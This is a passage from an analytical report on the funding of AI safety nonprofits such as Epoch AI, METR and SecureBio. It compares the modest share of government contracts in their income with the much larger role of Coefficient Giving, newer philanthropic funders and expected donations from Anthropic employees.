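All seven nonprofits have had at least one public payer since AISI opened in November 2023. Epoch AI has had three: DSIT, the EU AI Office and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. METR, SaferAI and SecureBio have had two each. Each additional public payer makes a nonprofit less reliant on a single funder, since each agency has its own budget and reasons to buy.

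The change is small when measured by share of income. Public money probably provides between 2% and 7% of income at the four American organisations for which the table has usable figures. The share could reach 14% at Rethink Priorities and may be higher still at SaferAI, which doesn't publish its income.

Survival is harder to judge because most of these organisations don't publish how much each donor gives. Epoch AI does for large donations, so it is the best one to test.

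In 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI raised about $17.7 million, of which Coefficient Giving provided $12.7 million. The rest, about $2.5 million a year, came from other sources, including clients. Epoch AI spent no more than $5.7 million in 2025 and is now roughly tripling its capacity. The table is based on the assumptions that its costs also triple and that it receives half of Lot 3, or about $350,000 a year.

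| | At its 2025 size | At three times that size |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $5.7m | $17m |
| Income without Coefficient Giving | $2.5m | $2.5m |
| Part of spending covered | 44% | 15% |
| How long the European money would last | About three weeks | About one week |

Epoch AI could probably have survived Coefficient Giving's exit at its 2025 size by cutting more than half its spending, but at its new size it would have to close most of its programmes unless another large donor stepped in. The $2.5 million may also overstate the money available, because some of it is client fees, and Epoch AI must spend part of those on the clients' work.

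The European contract barely changes this result. To replace Coefficient Giving at the larger size, Epoch AI would need about $14.5 million more in public money each year, over 40 times half of Lot 3.

Coefficient Giving is unlikely to stop funding Epoch AI suddenly. Epoch AI lists a $22.7 million grant from October 2026, almost exactly a third of the $68 million renewal, so it is probably the first of three yearly instalments. The main risk is that Coefficient Giving decides not to renew in 2029. Epoch AI could then run for a while on savings from earlier years. It could also sell its AI stocks, unless they had fallen for the same reason that the donor left.

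Coefficient Giving cites Epoch AI as a grantee that its staff encouraged to propose bigger plans. This may well be good for Epoch AI's research, but it also means the organisation has become more dependent on one donor in the same years that it gained three public clients.

### Whether the contracts mattered beyond their size

A small contract can still change an organisation's prospects. The best evidence is that public work seems to lead to more public work. Bidders for the European tender needed an earlier project to cite, as *Your AI safety org could get EU funding* warned, and SecureBio described the European award as its "second major government contract" for biological evaluations.

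Winning a contract against competitors also provides information that a grant often doesn't. A donor who worries that effective altruist funders mostly back people they already know could reasonably count the July 2025 contract in Rethink Priorities' favour.

Contract income may also be more flexible than donations. In 2024, only $1.5 million of Rethink Priorities' $18 million in contributions was unrestricted. Fees of all kinds brought in another $1.9 million, and the charity can spend whatever is left after doing the work as it likes. The British contracts were about 2% of its total income but nearly 10% of its unrestricted income. It had to spend most of the contract money on the work itself, so the benefit depends on its profit margin, which it hasn't published.

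Epoch AI says it prefers clients who make important decisions about AI, especially governments, because they give useful feedback about which questions matter. However, it can't always publish its work for them when the subject is sensitive.

There is much less evidence that government contracts persuaded donors to give more. Coefficient Giving attributes its faster spending to the possibility that transformative AI will arrive soon and its expectation that other donors will bring new money into the field, and doesn't mention government contracts. FAR.AI's funders committed their $30 million during 2025, before FAR.AI announced its European contract in February 2026. Some of them may have known about the bid, but FAR.AI didn't need the announcement to raise the money. The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio was for pathogen detection, which neither of SecureBio's government contracts covers.

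The contracts' length also limits how much they can help an organisation. Rethink Priorities' first two lasted less than three months each. Short contracts are normal for AISI's suppliers. Faculty's lasted four and a half months, Pattern Labs' lasted six with a possible extension of three, and RAND Europe's lasted six, according to DSIT (2026). Few researchers would leave a permanent job for a post with six months of funding, so an organisation needs donors' money to keep a team together between contracts. The European contracts last three years but are too small to support a team of any size at each partner.

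Buyers also choose the task. If a nonprofit thinks the most important question is one DSIT hasn't asked, it has to find another funder for that work. Rethink Priorities was still asking donors for unrestricted gifts more than four months after signing its largest British contract.

Apart from the money, the contracts seem to have mattered mainly because they made these nonprofits credible to other governments. That credibility could become important if public budgets grow.

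### Newer donors and AI company money

Other philanthropists have done much more than governments to reduce the field's reliance on Coefficient Giving. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives rough figures for AI safety giving. The table leaves out two small funds that have figures for only one year.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m |
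| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| Lightcone Commons, Manifund and BlueDot Impact | $6m | $30m |
| Total | $541m | $1,780m |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 74% | 56% |

The 2026 column is partly guesswork. The Longview figure, for example, is twice the increase in its reported total during the first half of the year. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than its own figure of $351 million, perhaps because it includes a broader fund. Even if the estimates are only half right, the other funders' giving grows by over $300 million in one year, at least 50 times the high estimate for public money.

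Much of this money comes from Longview, Macroscopic and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which all have ties to effective altruism. The OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, which don't, account for about 15% of the expected 2026 total, mostly from the OpenAI Foundation. An organisation can therefore have several large donors whose assumptions about AI are mostly the same.

Individual organisations show the same pattern. METR received $17 million from the Audacious Project and SecureBio received $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation, both from outside effective altruist philanthropy. Each amount is larger than the high total for all seven organisations' public awards. At Epoch AI, by contrast, newer donors haven't replaced Coefficient Giving at all.

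AI company employees could soon become the largest new source of funding. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, and that the promised shares were worth $112 billion when the company listed on the stock market in November 2026. If 1% of that went to organisations that test AI or study its risks, spread over 20 years, they would receive $56 million a year, about ten times the high estimate of public money for 2026.

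So far, donations from Anthropic staff are mostly promised rather than made. Pollard reported that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. In February 2026 the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion worth, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Olson (2026) noted in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation-matching programme, but there is no public total for how much of this money has reached AI safety groups. It is too early to say that staff donations have replaced Open Philanthropy's.

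This money also depends on the success of the companies that the nonprofits test. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is therefore coming to depend on their valuations. This seems right, because a crash in AI shares could reduce gifts from employees, the OpenAI Foundation and perhaps Coefficient Giving, and paying clients might cut their budgets at the same time. Coefficient Giving's main funders were also early investors in Anthropic, although a spokesperson said they moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally.

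Government budgets follow AI share prices much less closely than the wealth of AI donors does. A dollar of public money therefore protects a nonprofit better than a dollar from another donor whose wealth comes from AI, if the contract lasts long enough to cover a downturn.

The difference matters most to METR, because it can't accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. In March 2026, Transformer found that FAR.AI had no published conflict-of-interest policy on such gifts, and Epoch AI already takes money from the companies themselves. If Anthropic's staff give as much as they have promised, METR could have to compete for researchers against nonprofits with far more money, and its public income is currently too small to make up for the gifts it can't accept.
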